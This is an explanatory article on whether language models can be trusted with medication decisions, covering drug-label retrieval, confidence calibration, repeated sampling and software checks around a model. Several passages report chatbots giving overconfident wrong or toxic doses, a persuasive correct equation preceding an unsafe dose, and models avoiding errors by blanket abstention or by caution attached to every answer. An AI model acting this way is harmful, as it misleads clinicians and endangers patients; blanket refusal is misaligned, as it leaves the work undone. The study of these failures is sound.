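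This is a fair test of whether a model can learn a safety fact from a passage, but Rayeed and colleagues go too far in concluding that missing text, rather than poor reasoning about risk, explains why models fail on medication safety. None of their questions described a patient. A model could learn from a passage that verapamil is contraindicated in heart failure and still advise stopping it abruptly in a woman who needs it to control her heart rate.

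The link between the text and the models' scores is also only a correlation. The team did not have the models' training data, and developers may well have included drug labels, which are public. Coverage doesn't fully explain the gap either. Among facts that Wikipedia does name, Qwen2.5-14B recognized 84.2% of the indications but only 40.0% of the contraindications. The team suggests that articles state a drug's uses near the top and put its warnings in long lists. As a next step, the team proposes counting how often each fact appears in OLMo-2's training data, which its developer publishes.

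The word "contraindication" covers more in this study than it does on a drug label. The labels' contraindications sections listed only 2.6% of the study's contraindications. Four annotators read 50 cases that the computer search had failed to match, to check whether it had missed different wording. In 45 of the 49 cases on which a majority agreed, the section did not mention the disease. Most of the safety facts that the labels contained were in other sections, such as warnings and precautions. The annotators also read sentences that the search had matched. Of those about contraindications, more than four-fifths were warnings or advice to take care, and about a tenth were prohibitions.

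Many of the questions therefore tested whether a model could identify that a drug calls for caution in some disease, often a rare subtype. A model could do badly on them and still correctly list all five contraindications on the enoxaparin label. The low scores are a good reason not to rely on a small model's memory for a full list of a drug's risks, but they don't show how often it would miss a firm prohibition for a common drug.

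### Why both results can be true

Differences in the drugs tested explain much of the disagreement. Patients in general practice mostly take common medicines, such as statins, ramipril and aspirin, which appear constantly in the text that models learn from. Rayeed and colleagues gave every drug in their sample equal weight, however rarely doctors prescribe it. A model could know nearly everything it needs for the NHS patients but very little about rarely prescribed drugs. Most of its errors in general practice would then come from misusing facts, while most of its errors in a quiz on 574 drugs would come from missing them.

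The models also differed in size, with at most 14 billion parameters in the study of text coverage and about 120 billion in gpt-oss-120b. The smaller models all date from 2024. In the main test they had to recognize an answer without reasoning, while gpt-oss-120b could reason before it wrote its review. A larger model has probably learned more of the facts that ordinary text seldom mentions, so misuse would make up a larger share of its remaining errors. Nobody has shown this by running both tests on the same models.

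Both groups also designed tests that favoured the answer they reached. When a model answers a multiple-choice question about a drug and five diseases, it can get little wrong except the fact. In a medication review, it can recall the fact and still go wrong in many ways. The NHS researchers judged the cause of each failure by reading the output, and did not rerun the failed cases with the missing fact supplied to see whether the error went away. Such a rerun would be the most convincing test, and it would need real patients like theirs and supplied passages like those in the study of text coverage.

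Kousar and colleagues came closest to testing whether errors come from missing facts or from misuse of facts. They asked eight models questions about painkillers, and supplying the dosing rules reduced false approvals for only three of them.

Newer models still make errors in applying facts to a patient's case, but the evidence is less clear-cut than some papers suggest. *LiveMedBench*, a medical benchmark published in February 2026, analysed errors by the leading models in its comparison, which included GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. It attributed 35% to 48% of the errors to neglecting or failing to combine details of the case, and 22% to 32% to applying guidelines too broadly. It concluded that the models had the medical facts but struggled to apply them to patients with other illnesses or contraindications.

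The paper's figures don't fully support that. GPT-5.2's error rate was 37.5% for accuracy, only slightly lower than its 38.2% for safety. Five of the six models with listed error rates did best on accuracy, but a model with an accuracy error rate above one third has not clearly mastered the facts. It is also hard to assign one cause to an error. If a model recommends an ordinary dose to someone with weak kidneys, a reviewer may think it applied a guideline too broadly, even if the model never knew that the dose should change.

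Neither explanation seems to cover all medication errors. Missing facts are the more likely cause when a small model works from memory on an uncommon drug or a rarely mentioned risk. Misuse is more likely when a stronger model reviews familiar medicines, though missing facts about a particular threshold or brand can still cause errors. A hospital can find out which problem it has by asking the model to state the rule, supplying the correct rule if the answer is wrong, and then checking the model's decision again.

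### What retrieval can repair

Retrieval software usually splits reference documents into short passages and gives the model the ones that best match the question. If a regulator adds a contraindication, someone can update the document collection without retraining the model.

The choice of documents makes a large difference. Rayeed and colleagues tested this by replacing Wikipedia and PubMed passages with passages from drug labels for questions about contraindications. When the label named the disease, accuracy across the three models rose from 40.0% to 55.8%. When it did not, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Combining the two groups shows the overall effect:

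- label names the disease: 135 questions, from 40.0% to 55.8%
- label does not name it: 211 questions, from 17.1% to 12.2%
- all 346 questions: from about 26% to about 29%

The gain of nearly 16 points shrinks to about three because most of the questions concerned diseases that the label didn't name. But a fall in accuracy isn't always bad. When a Wikipedia or PubMed passage didn't mention the disease, the models chose "Not enough information" much more often, as a careful reader should.

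Even when given a label that named the answer, the models chose it only 55.8% of the time. They were small, and a current leading model would probably do better with the same label. But the result rules out the simplest version of the missing-facts explanation, that a model given the right document will answer correctly.

The search also has to cover the whole label. A system that searched only the "Contraindications" section would have found 2.6% of the study's safety facts, compared with 22.9% in the full document. For enoxaparin, it would find the contraindication after recent heparin-induced thrombocytopenia but miss the warning to use extreme caution with platelet inhibitors.

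Structured databases are another option. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), cited by Rayeed and colleagues, describes a system that answers questions about contraindications by searching drug databases. A database entry can link a drug directly to a condition that rules it out, so the software doesn't have to find one sentence in a long document. This suits questions such as whether a named drug is safe in pregnancy, but the user or the model still has to identify which condition to ask about.

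Rayeed and colleagues propose a design that combines these ideas. The software would first decide whether a question concerns a drug's benefits or its risks, and send questions about risks to databases and full labels. It would then check whether the retrieved passage names the exact condition. If the passage named only a broader family of diseases, the software would look up the specific types. If it named neither, the model would abstain and tell the user which source it had checked. So far they have tested only the step that sends questions about risks to the label.

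Some of the NHS failures would have been easy to prevent in this way. The researchers suggest automatic lookups in the British National Formulary, the standard UK guide to medicines, and in the NHS's dictionary of medicines. Either source should have shown that Monomil XL was not an opioid. Retrieving the guidelines could also have corrected the 11 wrong thresholds.

Retrieval would still have brought only a modest overall benefit. If it had removed all 25 factual failures, and those patients' reviews had contained no other mistakes, the number of fully correct reviews would have risen from 130 to 155, or 56% of the 277. Adding written British prescribing conventions could have prevented up to 30 more failures if the model had followed them. But the instructions had already explained why doctors use duplicate prescriptions, and the model still made the mistake with ramipril.

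### What retrieval leaves unrepaired

What a search of drug labels finds depends on the words in the query. Suppose the order for the 80-year-old woman reads "enoxaparin 50 mg twice a day for a clot in the leg". A search on those words should find the passage about the usual dose, and perhaps the one about weak kidneys. It may miss the passage about heparin-induced thrombocytopenia unless someone has already noticed that reaction in her history and added it to the query. Giving the model the entire label would include the contraindication, but the model would still have to find the diagnosis in a letter from another hospital and count the 60 days.

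Searching the patient's record as well as the label would help with this, provided the letter is in the record. But models can also overlook facts they have been given. *RxEval* (2026), a medication recommendation benchmark published in May, describes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored a documented allergy or a medicine the patient was already taking. In other cases, they failed to infer from laboratory values that the patient's kidneys were impaired and that the prescription had to change. These selected examples show that much stronger models than gpt-oss-120b still make such errors, but not how often.

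A drug label wouldn't have corrected the overlooked allergy, because the allergy was in the patient's details, which the model already had. In the failure with the laboratory values, a retrieved label might supply the rule to reduce the dose when creatinine clearance is below 30, but the rule would help only if the model calculated the clearance or recognized that it needed to.

Errors involving the kidneys and liver also deserve more attention than their number suggests. In *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, a study of hospital patients with pneumonia, respiratory physicians reviewed 45 of the system's errors and judged 43 safe but not ideal and two potentially unsafe. Both potentially unsafe errors occurred because the system did not adequately account for liver or kidney function. Two cases are too few to establish a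 pattern, but they resemble the failures in *RxEval*. A prescriber could easily miss such errors because the chosen antibiotic may be right for the infection.

The same physicians found no clinically significant invented facts and no wrongly applied rules in a random sample of 50 recommendations. This is encouraging, but a sample of 50 could contain no such errors even if the true rate were as high as about 6%. The result also suggests that a system can make few false statements and still occasionally give a dangerous dose.

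A model can also make errors when it works from retrieved text. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of medication errors made by OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The errors included a dangerously high dose and misread research. Retrieving a study doesn't prevent errors if the model misreads it, and a citation can make the wrong dose look more trustworthy.

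Understanding a correct rule may not be enough to decide what a patient should take. When the NHS researchers used established safety rules to search the records, the clinician disagreed in 22 of 73 cases that the flagged hazard needed action. The clinician agreed in every case involving anti-inflammatory painkillers in patients with peptic ulcers, but in only half of the cases in which methotrexate patients seemed to lack liver tests. In 20 of the 22 disputed cases the patient had some other problem, so a model that retrieved these rules and followed every one would have acted on the wrong problem in many of those patients.

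A drug label doesn't include why a particular woman is taking verapamil, or whether a frail patient would rather take fewer tablets than have a slightly lower risk of a heart attack. A doctor can find that out by asking the patient, a relative or the specialist who started the drug. A model can prompt the doctor to ask, but only if it detects that it has too little information to decide.

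## Whether a model's confidence shows when it is wrong

A model that sometimes gets doses wrong would be much safer if its confidence dropped when it was wrong. A hospital could let it handle the orders where its confidence was high and send the rest to a pharmacist. Overconfidence was the most common failure in the study of NHS medication reviews, which is one reason to doubt that this would work. But an overconfident model can still be slightly less confident when it is wrong, and that difference might be enough to identify the answers that need checking.

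### Calibration and discrimination

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. The most common measure of how far a model misses this is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers group the answers by confidence, usually into ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

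ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about doses. It gives 95% confidence for each of 60 answers, and 45 of those are right. It gives 70% confidence for each of the other 40, and 26 of those are right.

- 60 answers at 95%: 45/60 = 75% right, a gap of 0.20
- 40 answers at 70%: 26/40 = 65% right, a gap of 0.05
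- ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

The model's confidence is therefore off by 14 percentage points on average, and in this case it is always too high.

A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. It lacks *discrimination*, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that always gives 70% confidence scores 0.5. The model in the example scores only 0.56, because 15 of its 29 wrong answers had 95% confidence.

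ECE can also miss poor calibration within a bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 81% confidence and gets 91 right, then gives 100 at 89% and gets 79 right. It is less accurate when it is more confident. But both groups fall in the bin from 80% to 90%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. The *Brier score* avoids this problem because it doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

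### How sure a model must be to set a dose alone

Suppose a wrong dose costs 100 times as much as a pharmacist's review, and the pharmacist always catches the error. If *p* is the chance that the model's dose is right, acting without a review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100, while a review costs 1. Acting alone is cheaper only when:

(1 − p) × 100 < 1, which means p > 0.99

If a wrong dose is 1,000 times as bad as an extra pharmacist check, which is plausible for enoxaparin after a recent immune reaction to heparin, the confidence threshold rises to 99.9%. If the pharmacist catches only 80% of wrong doses, the original 99% threshold drops only slightly, to 98.75%.

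Most ways of asking for confidence are too coarse to show whether an answer meets such a threshold. In DoseBench, the test of questions about painkillers, Kousar and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 10, which allows nothing between 90% and 100%. Even on a scale from 0 to 100, models tend to answer in multiples of 5. The only figure above 99% is then 100%, so a doctor would need to know how often the model is wrong when it answers 100%.

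### Asking the model for a number

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in May and June 2024 on 2,522 questions from MedQA, asking for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Every model's typical confidence was between 90 and 100, and the scores did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC ranged from 0.51 for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. At the best cut-off for GPT-3.5, 95% of its right answers counted as confident, but so did 91% of its wrong ones.

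In 2026, Kousar and colleagues found much the same with dosing questions. The table gives each model's accuracy, how often its five answers to a question agreed, and its average stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement across five answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 82.9% | 60.1% | 58.3% | 0.313 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 86.0% | 78.7% | 66.4% | 0.237 |
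| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 90.6% | 88.9% | 84.5% | 0.292 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 85.1% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 0.405 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 80.5% | 81.9% | 80.7% | 0.325 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 92.6% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 0.332 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 77.9% | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 93.6% | 92.1% | 86.4% | 0.346 |

GPT-5.6-terra was about 90% confident on average and right about 55% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence of about 59% was close to its accuracy, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.313, which means that it was right too rarely when its confidence was high and too often when its confidence was low. GPT-4o-mini gave a confidence of 9 out of 10 both when it correctly rejected a single 1,500 mg dose of paracetamol and when it wrongly approved 2,000 mg twice a day.

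Kousar and colleagues ran the two newest models in the table with reasoning switched off, so these models might have done better under other settings. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, although high effort brought no further gain (0.121).

ConfidenceBench has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, none about medicine. Some are spatial puzzles or exact calculations, and others ask for a particular word in a famous book. The rest ask for facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same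 as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than someone guessing this way would.

The tie with the volunteer makes the models look better at judging their own answers than they are, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving 82.7% confidence every time. Varying its confidence from question to question lowered that score by 28%. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 in the same way, but varying confidence cut that score by half. The comparison is rough, because the volunteer was one person with internet access and a minute per question, but it suggests that the volunteer was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

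Still, the best models' confidence figures were informative, which GPT-3.5's hardly were. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of all, 0.367, behind the older Gemini 2.5 models. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than any in these tests, and Flash-Lite's score is a good reason to measure their calibration before relying on it.

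### Reading the model's own probabilities

A model's stated confidence is generated text, like the rest of its answer. Some software can read a more direct signal, which is the probability the model calculates for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) before writing one. If the answer to an exam question is a single letter, the probability of that letter indicates how strongly the model favoured it over the others.

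Bentegeac and colleagues found that these probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models. The probabilities' AUROC ranged from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o. They worked about equally well on basic science and clinical questions, which is encouraging for their use in decisions about patients.

The team then chose the cut-off that best separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right overall. For every 1,000 questions, its results work out at roughly:

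- above the cut-off: 703 right answers and 14 wrong ones
- below the cut-off: 187 right answers and 96 wrong ones

Someone who checked only the 283 answers below the cut-off would find 96 of the 110 mistakes. That would save a lot of work and be good enough for many uses. But if missing one mistake is as bad as having to do 100 extra reviews, missing the other 14 is as bad as having to do 1,400. It would then be better to review the remaining 717 answers too. A stricter cut-off might help, but the best one for GPT-4o already rounds to a probability of 100%.

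The method is also hard to apply to real prescribing. A dosing plan has many tokens and can be worded in many ways, so a low probability may reflect the wording and not the dose. Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, which makes the probability of the final token harder to interpret. Users often can't see the probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for this reason in 2024, and OpenAI does not release token probabilities for its reasoning models.

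The signal may also weaken on unfamiliar material. On a medical exam from mainland China, AUROC dropped to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because these small models were trained on little Chinese text. Kousar and colleagues tested token probabilities in the five open models on their dosing questions. ECE ranged from 0.331 to 0.450, worse than for stated confidence in all five. Qwen2.5-32B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 96.2% when it was right and 94.7% when it was wrong. The models' small size or the difficulty of dosing could explain this.

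### Asking the same question again

A doctor can also detect uncertainty without access to the model's probabilities, by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Hambrick and colleagues did this in an October 2026 study of antibiotic doses and found that the answers often disagreed.

They wrote three cases of severe kidney failure. One was a 25-year-old woman who had stopped producing urine and needed the antibiotic cefepime. Another was an 11-year-old boy, also on cefepime, with a machine continuously filtering his blood. The third was a 2-year-old girl who needed the antibiotic meropenem while a similar machine filtered her blood at a very high rate. In each case, the dose had to keep enough antibiotic in the blood at all times to stop a dangerous bacterium from growing.

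Between July and September 2025, six investigators put all three cases to six chatbots, almost always in their free versions. ChatGPT ran GPT-5 and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. The team compared the answers with doses that its kidney doctors, pharmacologists and pharmacists had agreed on after reading the literature. An answer got full credit if the dose, interval and infusion time all matched, and partial credit if only the daily total did. Each investigator also put the cases to one chatbot three times, in a new session each time.

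| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Matching pairs among three answers | Average variation in daily dose | Answers that acknowledged uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 2.25 of 3 | 50% | 9 of 18 |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 1.5 of 3 | 126% | 1 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 1.5 of 3 | 263% | 6 of 18 |
| Claude | 69.3% | 0.25 of 3 | 108% | 18 of 18 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 0.5 of 3 | 469% | 0 of 18 |
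| Gemini | 27.9% | 0.75 of 3 | 248% | 6 of 18 |

Agreement with the literature averaged 63%. The fourth column gives the difference between the highest and lowest daily dose as a percentage of the lowest. It reached 1000% in the worst case, so one answer recommended 11 times as much antibiotic as another for the same patient. A doctor who asked only once would not have seen that the answers varied. Some doses were also potentially toxic. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was producing no urine, and too much cefepime can damage the nervous system.

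When two answers differ this much, at least one is badly wrong, so disagreement is a good reason to call a pharmacist. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a dose is right. OpenEvidence was the most consistent chatbot and the most accurate, but Claude matched the literature as often as Perplexity did, even though Claude gave the same answer far less often when asked again.

In DoseBench, all eight models gave consistent answers more often than correct ones, by 25 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent, at 93.6%, but its accuracy was only 54.8%. Asking a question again can reveal a mistake if the model's answers vary, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time. For example, a model that always checks the daily total of paracetamol but never the single dose will approve 2,000 mg twice a day every time it is asked.

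The antibiotic study exaggerates the problem in some ways. There is little evidence on how to dose these patients, and specialists disagree. The choice of answer key also had a large effect on the scores. When the team compared the answers with LexiComp, a drug reference that many hospitals use, Claude's agreement dropped from 69.3% to 27.7% and the average for all six chatbots dropped to about 47%. Three cases are too few to rank the chatbots, and paid versions may do better. But the same chatbot also gave the same investigator very different doses for the same child, which a disputed answer key can't explain.

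### A correct equation and a wrong dose

Users may also judge an answer by how well it seems to be worked out. In one of its answers about the 2-year-old, Claude began with a correct calculation. The machine's filtering rate was 8,000 mL per hour for a standard body surface of 1.73 m², and the girl's surface area was 0.3 m²:

8,000 × 0.3 / 1.73 ≈ 1,390 mL per hour

It went on to estimate how quickly her body would clear meropenem, using standard equations and a published model of the drug. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day as a continuous infusion without showing how it had reached that dose, and added that this was 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The girl weighed 10 kg, so the figures should have been:

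- Claude's dose: 320 to 400 mg a day, or 1.3 to 1.7 mg/kg per hour
- the literature's dose: 80 to 120 mg/kg a day, or 800 to 1,200 mg a day

The daily dose was at most half of what she needed, which could have left a serious infection untreated. A nurse who followed the hourly figure and set the pump to 13 to 17 mg/kg per hour would have given her 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day, at least 2.6 times the highest recommended dose. The correct first step makes the answer more persuasive, even though both figures are unsafe.

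The same was true across the study. ChatGPT used equations for how the body handles a drug in 15 of its 18 answers, and the team judged them appropriate every time, but only half of its doses matched the literature. OpenEvidence used no such equations and did best. It may have found the right papers, since it cited real and relevant sources in all 18 answers. But citations weren't a reliable sign of a correct answer either. Perplexity's were also real and relevant whenever it gave them, yet it matched the literature only 69.3% of the time.

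### When caution carries no information

Across the six chatbots, 37% of the answers acknowledged uncertainty, including all of Claude's and none of ChatGPT's. Acknowledging it is more honest, given how little evidence there is for these patients, but a warning on every answer doesn't help a doctor decide which of Claude's doses to check. Such a warning has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling wrong answers from right ones, the same as no warning, and doctors may stop reading it.

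In 98% of their answers, the chatbots recommended measuring the drug's level in the blood. This advice is useful because a blood test can reveal a wrong dose regardless of the model's confidence.

Refusing to decide can be just as uninformative. With DoseBench's checklist, GPT-5.4-mini avoided false approvals mostly by answering that it couldn't tell. A model that sends every order to the pharmacist saves no reviews. Abstaining is useful only if the model does it more often when it is likely to be wrong.

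Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with exam questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a private question bank for doctors. They had GPT-4.1-mini find the most important clue in each question and rewrite the question without it, then added an option to abstain. An order for enoxaparin that omits the patient's reaction to heparin is missing information in a similar way.

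Human reviewers judged that an expert would decline to answer 38 of a sample of 49 of the incomplete questions. Models from the Qwen family abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. The models were usually right when they abstained, but they failed to abstain on 87% of the questions that the reviewers thought an expert would decline.

The instructions probably made this worse, because they told the models that exactly one option was correct and to "make your best effort and select the correct answer". A model might abstain more under the different instructions a hospital would give it. The sample was also small, and the Qwen models were much weaker than the best models of 2026.

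In the full results, models differed widely in how they used the option to abstain. When they reasoned step by step without examples, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 60% of the complete MedQA questions and 71% of the incomplete ones. It abstained almost as often when it had all the information as when it didn't, and its accuracy on the complete questions fell from 52.8% to 27.2%. Microsoft's phi-4 was more selective, abstaining on 2.7% of the complete questions and 7.2% of the incomplete ones, but it still answered nearly every question that lacked its most important clue.

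Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement, and Qwen abstained slightly less often with its "thinking" mode on. Machcha and colleagues list zero abstentions for four GPT models, but they also list zero for questions that had no option to abstain. The zeros may be missing data, so they are poor evidence that GPT models never abstain.

### Whether good calibration survives a change of task

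GPT-5 can be well calibrated on one kind of question and poorly calibrated on another. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 got 82.8% right with an average confidence of 80.9%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.040, compared with 0.119 for GPT-4o and 0.489 for Mistral-7B.

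The team then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19.2% of the time. Its average confidence dropped to 69%, which was far too small a drop, and its ECE rose to 0.600. GPT-4o chose the option about twice as often, 38.2% of the time, but its average confidence was 86%.

GPT-5 could still be safer than GPT-4o if a hospital acted only on answers with at least 80% confidence. The hospital would then accept a wrong answer on 18.6% of the changed questions with GPT-5, compared with 42.8% with GPT-4o. But with GPT-5 it would accept a wrong answer on only 3.4% of the original questions, so a hospital that relied on that figure would see more than five times the error rate it expected on the changed ones.

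The new option's claim of insufficient information was not quite accurate, because the questions were complete and only the right answer was missing from the choices. A model that had worked out that answer could reasonably reject the option. This probably explains some of the low abstention rate, but it doesn't justify high confidence in a wrong answer.

After the change, token probabilities showed uncertainty in Llama-3-8B but not in GPT-4o. Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97%, but the average probability of its chosen option was only 28%, close to the 25% it would have if the model had no preference among the four. For GPT-4o, the average probability was 88%, slightly higher than its stated confidence. Token probabilities were not available for GPT-5.

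Several methods can improve calibration, at least on the questions researchers tested. The simplest is to change the instructions. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to the original questions, the strongest of which told models that the information might be insufficient and that they should answer cautiously. GPT-4o's ECE improved from 0.119 to 0.079, while GPT-5's confidence hardly changed. GPT-5 had no good reason to become less confident, because the warnings removed no information from the questions and it still got 82% to 84% of them right. The team nevertheless treats its steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

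In Bentegeac and colleagues' tests, giving models three worked examples raised the AUROC of token probabilities from 0.70 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.73 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. The other models showed no clear improvement.

A hospital could also use a record of past answers to correct a model's confidence. For the model that answered 100 dosing questions, the hospital would treat 95% confidence as 75% and 70% as 65%. The ECE on those 100 answers would drop to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.56 because the correction doesn't change the order of the answers. Even the most confident answers were right only 75% of the time, far below the 99% threshold for acting alone.

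Such a correction also works only if new cases resemble the old ones. GPT-5's confidence needed almost no correction on the original MedMCQA questions, so a correction based on them would have left its average confidence at about 69% on the changed questions, where it was right 19% of the time.

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one in, for example, 90% of cases. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers and record the probability it gives to each right answer. They find the level that the right answer reached in 90% of those questions. For a new question, every option that reaches that level goes into the set. A set with one option suggests fairly high confidence. If the set for the 80-year-old woman with a clot included both 50 mg once a day and 50 mg twice a day, her doctor would know that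 the model's output did not settle the dose.

Machcha and colleagues used 30% of their questions to set the level and the rest to test it. When GPT-4.1 answered directly, its sets contained an average of 1.9 options for complete MedQA questions and 2.7 when the most important clue was missing, so its probabilities reflected the loss. The team also concludes that offering an option to abstain makes models more uncertain than removing a clue does. Part of that effect is automatic, because the extra option can enter the set. In one condition, GPT-4o's sets contained all five options without the option to abstain and all six with it, an increase unrelated to the patient.

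The 90% is also an average over all the questions. The sets could include the right dose for nearly every young patient, miss it for many old ones, and still average 90%. A hospital that chose the level using ordinary ward patients would have to test it again on people over 80 with weak kidneys before relying on it for their doses.

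## The case for trusting a model only with checks around it

If a model's confidence doesn't reliably show which of its doses are wrong, a hospital can put the safeguard outside the model. Supporters of this approach judge whether the whole system, including the model, produces safe doses. The model reads the patient's record and drafts a plan. Ordinary software does the arithmetic and blocks doses beyond fixed limits. The rules come from the drug label, and a pharmacist or doctor makes the decision.

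Parts of this arrangement are already in use. According to Doximity, a US company that sells AI tools to health systems, its assistant Doximity Ask gives doctors doses from validated tools instead of the model's memory. Each tool guards against a particular failure, such as an invented dose or improvised arithmetic. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, updated its guidance on annual wellness visits in November 2026. According to *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), AI may collect a patient's history and reconcile the list of medicines, but a clinician has to review the result.

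### Dividing the work

Ordinary software is reliable at arithmetic but poor at reading. Kousar and colleagues' simple program could not process most of their questions about painkillers, but a program will calculate the same clearance every time if it has the right age, weight and creatinine. Language models have the opposite strengths. Those in the same test could respond to every question but approved many forbidden doses, which is a good reason to put the limits in software that the model can't overrule. Models can also draft well. Waikar (2025) reports that a language model customized by Stanford researchers made fewer errors in prescription instructions than standard systems.

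For the 80-year-old woman with a clot in her leg, the model would read her record and pass her age, sex, weight and creatinine to the software. It would also find the letter from the other hospital about her reaction to heparin. The software would calculate a clearance of 25 mL/min and block the order because the reaction was 60 days ago, within the label's 100-day limit. The pharmacist would confirm the diagnosis and choose another drug with the doctor.

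The arrangement matters most when one part fails:

| What goes wrong | What should catch it | What could still let it through |
|---|---|---|
| The model compares the laboratory's eGFR of 38 with the threshold of 30 and drafts 50 mg twice a day | Software that calculates a clearance of 25 | An old weight or creatinine in the record |
| The model drafts 0.75 mg per kilogram because she is over 75 | The label, which limits that dose to a type of heart attack | A retrieved passage without its heading |
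| The plan stops the injections on day two, before warfarin works | The pharmacist, or software that checks for the five-day minimum | No review after the first day |
| The model misses the reaction to heparin | The pharmacist, by reading the letter or asking her | A pharmacist who relies on the model's summary |

The first row depends on the hospital choosing in advance which kidney function equation to use for each drug. Experts disagree about which to use, and the software will apply the hospital's choice to every patient, even if it is wrong. That is still better than a model that switches between equations, because a pharmacist can find the hospital's choice and challenge it.

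The last row is the most dangerous. If the model misses the letter and nobody has entered the reaction as an allergy, the software won't block the order. It will calculate the clearance correctly and find the correct rule for weak kidneys. The pharmacist will then see an order for 50 mg once a day, with the calculation and the label's wording attached. These will be accurate, but they will make the order look more trustworthy than an unchecked draft, even though the patient must not have the drug.

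### The arithmetic of checking

The share of orders that are still wrong after a review depends on two numbers:

errors that get through = model's error rate × share of those errors that the reviewer misses

Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of cases. A careful reviewer might miss 10% of its errors, while one who is swayed by a fluent answer might miss 60%:

- careful reviewer: 5% × 10% = 0.5%, or 5 wrong orders in 1,000
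- swayed reviewer: 5% × 60% = 3%, or 30 wrong orders in 1,000

A better model doesn't necessarily fix this. If the hospital buys a model that is wrong in only 1% of cases, but reviewers relax and miss 60% of the errors, then errors get through in 0.6% of cases, which is slightly worse than the old model with careful reviewers. It would be natural for them to relax, since a reviewer who has seen 99 good drafts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

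So a check is worth most when it is *independent*, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to miss an error because the model made it. A reviewer can fall short of this without being swayed at all, if the same cases are hard for both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 orders are hard. The model gets 40 of those wrong and only 10 of the other 900, which is still 5% overall. The reviewer misses 55% of errors in hard orders and 5% in easy ones, which averages 10% across all 1,000 orders. The errors that get through are:

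- hard orders: 40 × 55% = 22
- easy orders: 10 × 5% = 0.5
- total: 22.5 in 1,000, or about 2.3%

That is more than four times the 0.5% that the averages suggest. Doctors and models may well struggle with the same cases. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes research in which models showed the same kinds of cognitive bias as doctors, often more strongly. The software's calculation is more likely to be independent, because a misleading sentence in the notes can't change its arithmetic.

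Errors of omission are also hard to check, because a reviewer can go through a draft line by line and not notice what is missing. Fortune (2026) reports on NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, Harvard and a network called ARISE. They gave each AI system 1,100 real clinical cases, and physicians scored the answers for harm. Across all the systems, 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions.

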